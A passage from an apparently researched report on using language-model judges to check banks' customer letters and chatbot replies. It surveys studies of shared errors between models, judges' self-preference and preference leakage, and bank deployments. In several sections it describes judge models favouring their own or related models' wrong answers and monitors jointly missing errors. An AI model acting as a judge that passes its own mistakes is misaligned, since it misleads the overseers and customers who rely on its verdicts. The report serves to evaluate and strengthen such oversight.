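similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities they give to each option and adding up the products. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models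 would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so a company reusing its own work could not explain the result. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the better models were not simply failing on the same few very hard questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a bank would use.

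Both studies cover models from early 2025 or before and rely on multiple-choice questions. Models that write letters can be wrong in many more ways than a list of options allows, so two of them should make exactly the same mistake less often. But a judge can still accept the generator's mistake without making the same one itself.

### When the judge approves the mistake

Kim and colleagues simulated a judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge gave models less accurate than itself higher marks than they deserved, especially models from the same developer, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also gave more accurate models lower marks than they deserved, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

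Suppose a judge answers each question itself and passes any draft that matches its answer. If the judge is also wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it will pass 30% of the generator's errors. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, it would pass about 17%. A real judge reads the draft before deciding, so it might notice an error it would have made itself, or a fluent draft might lead it to accept an error it would have avoided.

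Goel and colleagues tested judges that did read the answers. They took 8,707 questions that make sense without a list of options, had 39 models answer them in their own words, and asked nine judge models to mark each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers right for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, and the Llama model scored 51%.

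These marks look biased and far too generous, although the two versions of the test are not strictly comparable. Replacing the judge with a model less similar to the generator would deal with the bias, but it might not make the marking stricter.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated shared errors caused by models accepting claims too readily from those caused by correlation between the models. They gave 15 open models the same true and false claims from five datasets and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. With the models' own yes-or-no answers, this happened for 30.2% of false claims. When they adjusted the cut-offs to correct for over-acceptance, the figure fell to 13.3%. Independent errors would have produced 9.3%, and correlation added the other 4 points. In this test, over-acceptance therefore caused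 far more of the shared errors than correlation did. A bank can reduce over-acceptance with a stricter prompt or cut-off, but this produces more false alarms.

Shared errors are hard to count without labelled examples, because two models that agree on a falsehood look just like two that agree on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. A bank could ask two judges about two statements of which exactly one must be true:

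- The bank may change the Reward Saver's rate during the year.
- The bank may not change the Reward Saver's rate during the year.

If both judges accept both statements, both have made an error, and the bank knows this without looking up the terms. The rate of shared errors is at least the share of such pairs. Unlike the overlap method borrowed from ecology, this method does not assume that the judges err independently.

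This check misses an error when both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. In three of the datasets, after the correction for saying yes too often, cases where both statements were accepted revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' text answers shared. A judge that has learned to answer such pairs consistently will reveal fewer errors, so a low count of these cases is not good evidence that the judges are reliable.

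### A panel of nine

The panel of nine models that was worth about two votes came from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli tested it mainly on 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. This task is close to a groundedness check on a single claim. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two explanations better fits a short story. Kohli added a fourth test, RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two replies.

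Kohli also simulated how often the majority would have been right if the nine judges had kept their individual error rates but voted independently:

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

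The panel never clearly beat its best member, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. A bank would need labelled examples to find out which judge is best, but it needs those anyway to measure a catch rate.

Unanimous verdicts are the most worrying because a bank would be tempted to send a draft that nine models had all passed. On MNLI, the nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

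Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and took the majority view as correct. The prompt also asked for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" without defining them, and when all nine judges were wrong, they had most often chosen "contradiction". They may have read that word more loosely than the human annotators did. However, rewording the prompt did not change the correlation, and even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human annotators varied more, and Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes.

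A bank could have the same trouble with a vague policy. If the rule bans letters that "pressure" customers, several judges may all apply the word too narrowly and pass the same pushy letter. Adding judges would not fix this, but a clearer rule might.

Kohli's average correlations between judges run from 0.33 to 0.46, and Gorbett and colleagues found 0.25 for text answers. The earlier example, in which two checkers each miss 15% of 200 bad drafts, assumed a higher correlation of 0.5. At 0.25, about 11 bad drafts would get past both checkers, and at 0.46 about 16, compared with 4 or 5 if the checkers erred independently.

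### Whether a judge favours its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or a related model's, more highly than it deserves. Many early studies measured how often judges chose their own summaries or chat replies, where no one can be certain which text is better. A strong model may therefore have chosen its own answer because the answer was good.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, factual questions and short programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair twice in opposite orders.

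Much of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were correct 95% to 97% of the time when they chose their own answer. On the other tasks, they were correct 81% to 89% of the time. Models that were better at answering questions were also better at judging other answers.

The exception was when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. Stronger judges made fewer errors overall, but when they did make one, they were generally more likely than weaker judges to choose it over the correct answer.

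Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this does not show favouritism, because a judge that gets a maths problem wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. To test this, they had each judge compare a better answer with its own worse one, and then compare the same better answer with another model's worse one. They counted self-preference only to the extent that the judge chose its own worse answer more often than the other model's.

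*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reran four earlier studies this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Its abstract reports that only 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant. An example here is one judge model tested on one dataset, not a single verdict or a unit of bias, and the results table shows a significant excess over the baseline in 28 of 54 such tests. The size of the effect shrank much more. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, leaving 10.4%. The paper's plain-language summary describes the 89.6% as a share of reported instances, which would be a different finding.

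The number of significant tests also depends on how many wrong answers each judge gave. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong maths answers by 9.4 points over the baseline, but there were only 29 of them and the result narrowly missed significance. A larger sample might have made it significant.

The bias persists in strong models. On factual questions, the excess rose steadily with size among the Qwen judges, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 points for the largest. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 23.3 points. This fits the claim by Chen and colleagues that stronger models favor their own errors more, although the effect is much smaller than the original figures imply. By contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker news summaries less often than they chose other models' weaker summaries.

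The bank needs to know why a judge passed a wrong letter, because the remedies differ. If the judge favours its own text, a judge from another developer should help. If it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones on the subject, another developer's model may have the same problem, and the bank needs a judge with more knowledge or better evidence. The baseline results suggest that lack of knowledge is usually the larger problem. However, all of this evidence comes from experiments in which the judge chose between two answers, while a judge that checks a letter before release is given only one.

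### Models trained on each other's text

A bank can introduce this kind of bias without noticing if it trains a small generator on letters written by a large model, then uses the same large model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Preference Leakage* (2025). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote replies to 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of replies. The three large models then judged the small models' answers against each other.

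The preference leakage score compares the win rate that a small model gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from two judges. If its teacher awards it 60% of contests and the other judge 40%, the average is 50% and the teacher's figure is a fifth higher, so the score is 20%. Li and colleagues average this over both small models in a contest:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
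|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the two judges and close to zero otherwise. A bank therefore cannot assume that two models favor different outputs just because different companies made them. The bias grew with the share of model-written text in the training data. It was strongest in the smallest student models, perhaps because they learn a teacher model's format and phrasing more easily than its substance.

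The score measures disagreement between judges, without human labels to show which judge was right. It also reflects judgments of which reply is better overall, and these depend heavily on style. A narrow instruction, such as finding the word "guaranteed" next to a variable rate, leaves less room for stylistic preference. It is still safest to record which models wrote the training data for both the generator and the checker.

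### Questions the judge cannot answer

In a 2025 paper, *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues tested how a judge model's lack of knowledge affects its marking. People marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to a new set of difficult business and finance questions. Judge models agreed well with the human markers on questions the models could answer themselves, but much less well on questions they could not. A good overall score hid this weakness because the judges could answer many of the questions.

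Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person largely fixed the problem. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human markers more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written references. A bank could use this approach for common questions about withdrawals, fees and account opening, because it can write approved answers to them. The approach is less useful for advice, because no one has written the right answer to a retired saver's particular question in advance.

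A reference may also be insufficient when a good answer depends on argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models scored satisfactorily on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but all three failed the written case analysis. A judge model's marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

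Karp and colleagues describe the judge's task as comparing an answer with a reference, so the judge apparently did not rely only on its own knowledge. The models' faults included invented material, wrong citations and weak legal argument. A list of correct points helps a judge notice that a point is missing, but helps less in deciding whether the reasoning is sound. Results from three models on one exam are too few to show how often a judge would make mistakes on such work, but they do show the danger of trusting a judge because the models involved do well on short factual questions. Suitability advice also mixes facts that are easy to test with reasoning that is not.

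### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common advice is to use a judge from another model family, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

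Part of the reason is that the added families included some weak models, and a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the gain from its greater independence. Among families with several models each, accuracy was about equal, yet pairing models from different families still gained a point at most. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a bank would learn far more from testing the pair it intends to use than from checking who made the models.

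Kohli's results agree. In the panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges were all from different model families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

This result and the overlap of only 9.6% in self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found across developers seem to conflict because they cover different questions. Tan and colleagues included every question on which the first model had made such an error, including many that the second, larger model probably got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Both results are consistent with the idea that a second model helps mainly when it knows more than the first.

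Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and less often still when they were models built to reason at length. Those models were also trained differently, so length may not be the only cause. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, reasoning helped in some cases, but the Qwen judges tended to favour their own answers more when they reasoned. In Kohli's panel, asking every judge to reason raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning may prompt a single judge to reconsider, yet lead several judges to the same plausible but wrong argument. A bank should test reasoning on its own letters before accepting the delay it adds.

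The evidence is stronger for giving the judge a reference answer, at least where a question has a definite answer. The reference supplies knowledge that the judge lacks and that another model may lack too. For most factual claims in a letter, the current product terms can serve as the reference.

Training on labelled examples also reduces shared errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, two probes trained on labelled claims accepted the same 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' text answers. Almost all of this gain came from better accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. The source of the labels also matters. FinGuard's labels came from a panel of Qwen models, so the checker could have learned any misreading of the rules that those models share. Labels from a bank's own compliance staff would avoid this, though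 they cost far more.

The argument for independence is clearest for checks done by code, although they have the least direct evidence. A program that compares a rate with the product record was not trained on the same web pages as the generator, and writing style cannot sway it. None of these experiments measured how often code and a judge miss the same bad draft. Both can still miss the same error if a model picks the wrong product out of the letter or the record is wrong.

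### What a test on customer messages would need

These experiments used exam questions, sentence pairs, film reviews, CVs and chatbot contests, not messages that a firm had sent or planned to send to customers. Most used models that are at least a year old. Newer models get more facts right, which should reduce the number of shared errors, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that the remaining errors could overlap more.

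A bank can test for shared errors itself. It would collect bad drafts from its own generator and equally bad drafts on the same subjects from an unrelated one, mix them, and have the judge check them all. If the judge catches 85% of the unrelated generator's errors and 70% of the bank's own, shared errors are the likely reason for the gap. The bank would need about 120 bad drafts from each generator to have a good chance of detecting a gap that large. At a 2% error rate, staff would have to read about 6,000 drafts from each to find them. Drafts that customers have complained about would be quicker to collect, but would leave out errors that customers didn't notice.

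Errors caused by shared faulty material need a separate test, which is cheaper to run. The bank can deliberately give the generator last month's rate sheet and run the judge twice on each draft, once with the same old sheet and once with the current one. If the judge catches an error only with the current sheet, a better judge model would also have missed it with the old one. The bank can test its policies the same way by removing one rule from the text that both models receive. It can also withhold the page with the withdrawal penalty to see whether the judge ever requests the missing evidence.

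## What banks report from systems in use

The experiments on shared errors used exam questions and sentence pairs, but several banks now use language models to draft real letters or check real files. Readers can compare these systems by what the model may write, what checks it, who releases the result, what the bank measured and who reported the figures. Some of the best-documented systems check internal files and never write to customers.

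### Complaint letters at NatWest

Since November 2024, a major UK bank has used a language model to generate tens of thousands of letters telling customers how it has resolved their complaints. Batra, Anatolakis and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Operationalising LLMs for Compliance-Critical Letter Writing in Financial Services*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The bank is evidently NatWest, because Iglesias, an engineer at NatWest, lists the paper among those NatWest presented at the conference.

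During development, the system cut drafting time by 62% and raised letter quality by 30%. The paper's abstract does not define quality or identify who scored it. It also does not specify whether drafting time includes staff's checks of the draft, which could take up much of the time saved.

After launch, the bank doubled the share of complaints it resolved within three days. The letters may not explain the whole increase, because NatWest Group announced in July 2025 that it had also introduced models to help sort complaints into categories. Faster sorting alone would resolve more complaints within three days. A quick answer can also be wrong. If only 1% of 20,000 letters contained a serious error, 200 customers would have received one.

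A judge model continuously monitors the letters for compliance, and the team also uses it to improve the generator's prompt. Using one judge for both jobs can hide the judge's errors. For example, if the judge checks that each letter gives a reason for the bank's decision but tends to overlook incomplete answers, picking prompts that score well will raise the score even if more letters leave part of the complaint unanswered. The team would notice only if compliance staff marked a fresh sample of letters after each change. The abstract doesn't report what share of breaches the judge catches or how its verdicts compare with those of compliance staff.

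It is also unclear whether the judge can stop a letter. "Monitoring" could mean a check before release or only a score calculated afterwards.

The abstract also does not state whether a person approves every letter. NatWest's other publications suggest that staff work with the drafts. *2025 publications*, a list of the bank's research, describes the system as one for drafting letters, and the July 2025 announcement describes models that assist with drafting and make staff more productive. These descriptions could fit a system in which staff approve every letter or one in which they open only some.

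NatWest is more explicit about a newer tool, which it is testing under the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme. NatWest Group says the tool investigates a complaint across several data sources and gives a complaint handler a summary to approve. The bank uses people and software to evaluate the tool, and tracks measures such as accuracy and hallucination daily. Omissions are hard to spot in a summary. If the tool overlooked a phone call in which the customer reported a bereavement, the summary would look complete, and the handler would have to open the original records to find the gap.

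Yorkshire Building Society, a customer-owned lender, has a similar arrangement. Microsoft's *How Yorkshire Building Society is using AI to give colleagues more time* describes three AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. One summarises complaints, one searches policies and past cases, and one helps staff draft final responses. Microsoft, which supplied the software, says the drafting agent saves up to 26 minutes per use. The article gives no error rate.

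### Judges and a new chatbot at Lloyds

Lloyds Banking Group wants to offer financial guidance through a chatbot to people who cannot afford an adviser. A mistake in that guidance could cost a customer more than a clumsy complaint letter would. Ranil Boteju, then the bank's chief data and analytics officer, described a method he called "agent as a judge" in Computer Weekly's *Using AI agents as judges in GenAI workflows*. One model produces an answer, and several others review and score it against FCA guidelines and the bank's internal rules.

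Lloyds developed the method with Aveni, a Scottish startup it has invested in. Aveni's FinLLM is a language model for UK financial services. The bank first tested the method in a chatbot that helps internal auditors find information, where mistakes are much less risky than in a conversation with a customer. Boteju said that the bank was still refining the checks and that people would keep a role. The interview contains no error rates.

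The bank has each judge assess an answer separately, so that one judge's verdict doesn't influence another's. The judges can still make the same mistakes, as in the panel of nine judges that was worth only two independent votes. If FinLLM both wrote the guidance and served as a judge, the bank would also have to test whether FinLLM approved its own mistakes.

ZenML's *Building an Agentic Financial Guidance Chatbot from Deterministic Foundations* describes a guidance chatbot that Lloyds began building in early 2025. The bank released it to employees in a live version of the Lloyds app that customers cannot download. This is a sensible halfway stage because employees ask real questions and may recognise a wrong answer about a product. But they probably ask clearer questions than most customers, and few will be like a retired saver who has never invested.

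### Checks on internal files

*AutoQA* and a prototype at Erste Bank check internal files rather than messages to customers. They are still useful evidence because they test real files against the banks' own rules.

*AutoQA* reviews customer due diligence, a bank's checks on who a new business customer is and what risks it brings. Fixed rules do most of the checking, and a language model handles selected steps that need reasoning. Each step produces an outcome and a short justification, and analysts remain involved. The system is in use at a leading UK financial institution, where it agreed with human judgement more than 85% of the time and cut review time by 55%.

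Like accuracy, the agreement rate can hide missed faults when faults are rare. If analysts find fault with 100 of 1,000 files, a system that agrees with them on 850 files could have caught all 100 faults or none of them. The analysts' judgments are also an imperfect standard, since one reason for building *AutoQA* was that manual reviews were inconsistent.

During an internship at Erste Bank in Austria, Voboril built a prototype to check corporate loan applications, described in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026). The prototype uses Claude Opus 4.8, a strong general model, in two steps.

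In the first step, the model reads the bank's lending policy, which has 90 numbered paragraphs, and extracts the rules that apply to the content of an application. Separating this step lets experts correct the rules before the software uses them, and the bank needs to repeat it only when the policy changes. Voboril ran this step five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules and found all 16 that an expert had marked as critical.

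During extraction, the model keeps a rule only if it can find the relevant information in at least one sample application. This removes rules about internal procedures, but it could also remove a rule requiring information that account managers habitually left out. A bank that built its letter checks from past letters would run the same risk with a disclosure that staff had always forgotten.

In the second step, the model checks an application against one rule at a time and returns a verdict with evidence. Voboril tested 36 rules on 11 real applications, making 396 checks. The model marked 290 as compliant and raised an objection in the other 106, nearly ten per application. In 25 of those it reported missing information, mostly because a rule referred to documents it could not access.

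The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from policy that the bank may permit but staff must document. The checker marked 11 of them (85%), but with so few cases the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. The 85% also covers only exceptions that people had already found. The checker found some that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral, but nobody knows how many both the checker and people missed.

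The two misses have different causes. In one, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. A clearer definition of the verdicts should fix this. In the other, the application listed conditions from an earlier loan near the end, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one. It passed the rule instead of using its verdict for missing information or the one for manual review, either of which would have been better. A letter checker could make the same mistake if a customer's file contained the terms of both an old account and a new one.

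Voboril reports that the prototype tends to flag too much. Voboril did not count all the false alarms, because an expert would have had to review every finding. Voboril prefers over-flagging to missing violations, which is reasonable for a loan file that staff will study anyway. At a bank that sends thousands of letters a day, reviewing the false alarms would take much more staff time.

### One question for each rule

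Checking one rule at a time also works for letters. *One Prompt Per Rule*, by Gupta, a data science manager at Capital One, describes a system for checking customer notices at a large US financial institution. One example is an adverse-action letter, in which a lender tells an applicant that it has refused them credit. One regulatory requirement called for the letter to contain a FICO score, a widely used US credit score, so the team asked the model whether the score was there, rather than whether the letter complied with the law. The model had to answer yes or no, justify the answer and quote the words that supported it.

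Such a question establishes only that a score is there. To find out whether the letter is right, a lender would need further questions, some of which require evidence from outside the letter:

| Question | Evidence | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letter contain a credit score? | The letter | Judge model |
| Is it the score that the lender used? | The letter and the application record | Code |
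| Does the letter give reasons for the refusal? | The letter | Judge model |
| Are they the actual reasons? | The letter and the record of the decision | Judge model or a person |

Narrow questions make errors easier to trace. If the checker wrongly rejects letters because it doesn't recognise a score printed in a table, staff can correct the prompt for that question without changing the others. They can also measure the catch rate for each rule, which reveals poor results on hard rules that an overall rate could hide. AdaGuard similarly gives a separate verdict on each policy, although it receives the policies as a list.

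Even a narrow question may get different answers from one run to the next. Gupta recalls that the system once flagged a notice as non-compliant, then passed it two runs later. Repeating the check can help. If the checker flags a particular bad notice in 70% of runs, one run misses it 30% of the time, but three runs all miss it only 2.7% of the time. The bank could hold any notice flagged in at least one run, though this would also produce more false alarms. Repetition won't catch a breach that the model passes every time.

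Gupta's team also had to build a set of documents with answers verified by compliance experts. Without it, they could not tell whether a new prompt had made the model more accurate or only more confident. They compared the model's reasons with a human reviewer's and found that several correct answers had bad reasons. For example, a model might answer yes to the question about the FICO score because it mistook another three-digit number for the score. A reviewer could catch this mistake by reading the quotation, but not from the answer alone.

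AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes a similar method, which the accounting firm PwC used to test a tool that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's clients. PwC turned the requirements in the tool's instructions, such as those on promissory words, into prompts for a judge model. It also had a judge compare each draft with the data supplied to the tool, to find contradictions and hallucinations.

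This method shows whether the generator follows its instructions. It cannot show that the bank forgot to include a rule, because the judge's questions come from those same instructions. To find missing rules, a compliance officer would need to write a second list of questions directly from the rulebook. PwC also had the tool write several emails for the same customer and measured how similar they were. Like semantic entropy, this measure misses any error that the generator repeats every time.

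### Assistants that answer customers directly

In a live chat, having a person approve each reply would often be too slow. NatWest addressed this in 2024 with Cora+, a version of its customer chatbot that uses generative models. According to Computer Weekly's *Wendy Redshaw, chief digital information officer, NatWest Retail Bank*, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the answers and a second GPT model was trained to judge them. The two models probably came from the same developer, so the bank would have needed to test whether they missed the same errors. According to NatWest Group, the number of tasks for which Cora used generative AI had grown from four to 21 by the end of 2025, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

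Capital One's Chat Concierge, which compares cars and books test drives on the websites of US car dealers, has a more elaborate check. VentureBeat describes four agents: one talks to the customer, a second plans what to do, an evaluator then checks their work against the bank's policies and rules, and a fourth explains the plan to the customer. Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* reports that the check includes looking for hallucinations and simulating the plan to see whether the outcome would break a rule.

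If the evaluator rejects a plan, the second agent has to correct it, and this continues until the evaluator accepts one. The loop works well when the planner can produce a good plan. But suppose a customer asks for something that the dealer's data cannot answer, so that every plan is bad, and the evaluator has a 15% chance of missing the fault each time. If those chances are independent, a bad plan gets through within k attempts with probability:

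1 − 0.85ᵏ

This comes to 39% after three attempts, 56% after five and 80% after ten. A bank using such a loop should therefore limit the number of attempts and then pass the conversation to a person. It should also record the rejected versions, because a plan that passed on the sixth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* adds that a person behind the scenes checked key outputs, such as whether the assistant had suggested an appointment at midnight on a Sunday. A few lines of code could check that more reliably. Capital One deliberately chose low-stakes tasks and kept generative AI away from credit decisions. TWIML's *How Capital One Delivers Multi-Agent Systems with Rashmi Shetty*, a 2026 podcast that the bank sponsored, mentions that the assistant now helps buyers get pre-approved for financing.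 A conventional credit model may still make that decision, but an error in explaining it would matter more than suggesting a bad time for a test drive.

Newer assistants go further into financial products. One, from the US loan marketplace LendingTree, discusses mortgages. HKU SPACE's *How LendingTree built a multi-agent mortgage assistant on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of a supplier's article, describes two safety checks that run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slower one. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails filters customers' messages and the model's replies for content such as hate speech and personal data, and a classifier based on a language model enforces LendingTree's own conversational policy. The classifier is important because Bedrock's filter caught only about half of the finance breaches in the POLY-GUARD test. Neither a hate speech filter nor a conversational policy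 is designed to detect a wrong mortgage rate, which requires a groundedness check.

Chime, a US financial technology company with 9.5 million members, concentrated on testing its assistant, Jade. ZenML's *Building an AI Financial Co-Pilot with Compliance-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes how Chime's legal and compliance staff helped to write the tests, including attempts to provoke bad answers, and how judge models scored the results. The scores give the people who approve a new version some evidence, and involving compliance staff should reduce the risk that engineers and judge models share a misreading of the rules. But an assistant that does well on the tests can still give a bad reply to a question that nobody thought to test.

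*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt Bank's assistant, which answers questions and handles payments. The assistant has fixed guardrails, asks a person to confirm before it acts, and keeps an audit trail. For a payment, that person is presumably the customer, who can tell whether the software understood her request because she knows whom she wants to pay and how much. But she is poorly placed to check what the bank tells her about, for example, its savings rate, because she asked in order to find out.

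### What the banks measured

The headline results mostly concern speed and use:

| System | Whom it serves | Main published result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatWest complaint letters | Customers | 62% less drafting time, 30% higher quality | The bank's own staff |
| Yorkshire Building Society responses | Customers, through staff | Up to 26 minutes saved per use | The supplier |
| Lloyds guidance chatbot and judges | Employees in testing | No error rates | The bank, in interviews and talks |
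| *AutoQA* | Internal reviewers | Over 85% agreement, 55% less review time | The system's developers |
| Erste Bank prototype | Internal reviewers | 11 of 13 known exceptions marked | An intern at the bank |
| Chat Concierge | Car buyers and dealers | Dealers' engagement measures up by as much as 55% | The bank |

Only the Erste Bank figure counts faults that the checker missed. It comes from a prototype, and the author, who had no product to sell, discussed both misses openly. Suppliers and banks with a system in use have more reason to publish a time saving than a list of wrong letters. A bank that abandoned a checker because it let through too many breaches would probably publish nothing, so the public record likely overrepresents successes.

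The banks may well have better figures that they have not published. NatWest tracks hallucination in its newer complaints tool daily, and any bank whose staff edit drafts could record what they change. To be useful to others, a report would need to give the number of drafts, the share that were bad, and how many of those the checker flagged. The people who labelled the drafts should not have seen the checker's results. They should also have read some drafts that it passed, because flagged drafts alone reveal false alarms but not misses.

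Time savings can also hide a loss of quality. If staff approve letters in half the time, they may be working from better drafts or reading less carefully. A bank could tell which by slipping letters with known errors into the queue and comparing how many staff catch before and after the change.

### Four ways to release a message

These systems suggest four main designs for releasing messages. They differ mainly in what happens to a draft when the checker finds nothing wrong:

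| Design | Draft that passes the check | Draft that fails the check | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only, with human approval | A named person must release it | The same person corrects it | Yorkshire Building Society's complaint responses |
| Triage | Software releases it | A person decides | The notice reviews that Gupta describes |
| Automatic release after a check | Software releases it | Software rewrites or blocks it | LendingTree's assistant |
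| Approved wording | Software sends text that people approved earlier | Software sends a standard reply or calls a person | Lloyds' older chatbot |

Having staff approve every draft takes far more time than triage, in which they read only the flagged ones. In the earlier example, a bank produces 10,000 drafts a month, of which 200 are bad, and its checker flags 660 drafts and misses 30 bad ones. If reading a draft takes three minutes, human approval takes 500 hours a month and triage takes 33. But triage sends the 30 missed drafts straight to customers, while human approval gives staff a chance to notice them. How many they notice depends on how carefully they read, which is harder to keep up when the checker has already passed about 9,300 of the drafts.

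Automatic release doesn't require anyone to read drafts regularly. The same 30 bad drafts still reach customers, along with any errors that rewriting leaves or introduces and the checker misses. This can be acceptable for messages about a test drive, where the worst result is usually a wasted journey, but it is hard to justify for a recommendation to put £40,000 into shares.

A bank can use different designs for different kinds of message. According to Euromoney, Commonwealth Bank of Australia lets an AI agent deal with simple payment disputes, while more complicated ones, such as fraud, involve more human work. Sorting messages by subject is easier for the software than sorting them by the checker's verdict. To send the retired saver's letter to a person, it only has to recognise that the letter recommends an investment, without judging whether the recommendation is suitable. The bank could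 then automatically release only messages about matters such as opening hours, and require approval for anything that might count as advice.

Approved wording gives the model the least freedom. The compliance team writes the sentences in advance, and the model chooses the right template and fills its gaps:

```
The {account} pays {rate} a year. This rate is {rate type}.
If you take money out before {date}, we will charge {penalty}.
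```

With this template, the letter cannot claim that a fund "has always beaten cash", and it cannot leave out the withdrawal penalty. Code can compare every filled gap with the product record. The main remaining risk is that the model picks the wrong template or account, and the customer receives a correct letter about something she did not ask about. A checker for this design needs to compare the template with the customer's question as well as with the bank's records.

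The design also takes a lot of work. Lloyds has run a scripted chatbot since 2015, and the team behind it has about 100 people, according to ZenML. Someone has to write and approve wording for each new question, and an unusual request may not fit any of it. This helps to explain why banks are trying generative systems. In ZenML's *Risk Management and Production Deployment Practices for Generative AI Agents* (2026), a panel that included Lloyds described a move from building up scripted systems to constraining generative ones. A scripted system usually gives no useful answer to an unforeseen question, whereas a generative one gives a fluent answer that may be wrong, and the bank depends on its checks to find out.

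## Studies of people approving AI drafts

Human approval stops errors that a bank's models miss only if the person approving the draft notices them. Few published experiments test whether bank staff notice such errors in customer letters. The closest evidence comes from lending, from doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients, and from laboratory studies of people searching for rare things.

### Reviewers in lending

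In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked in underwriting or loan processing to review loan applicants' documents. AI agents had altered all 134 files, changing names, addresses and account numbers but leaving amounts and dates alone. The reviewers didn't know this, though they had been told to report doubts about authenticity. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) cited a real sign of the alteration.

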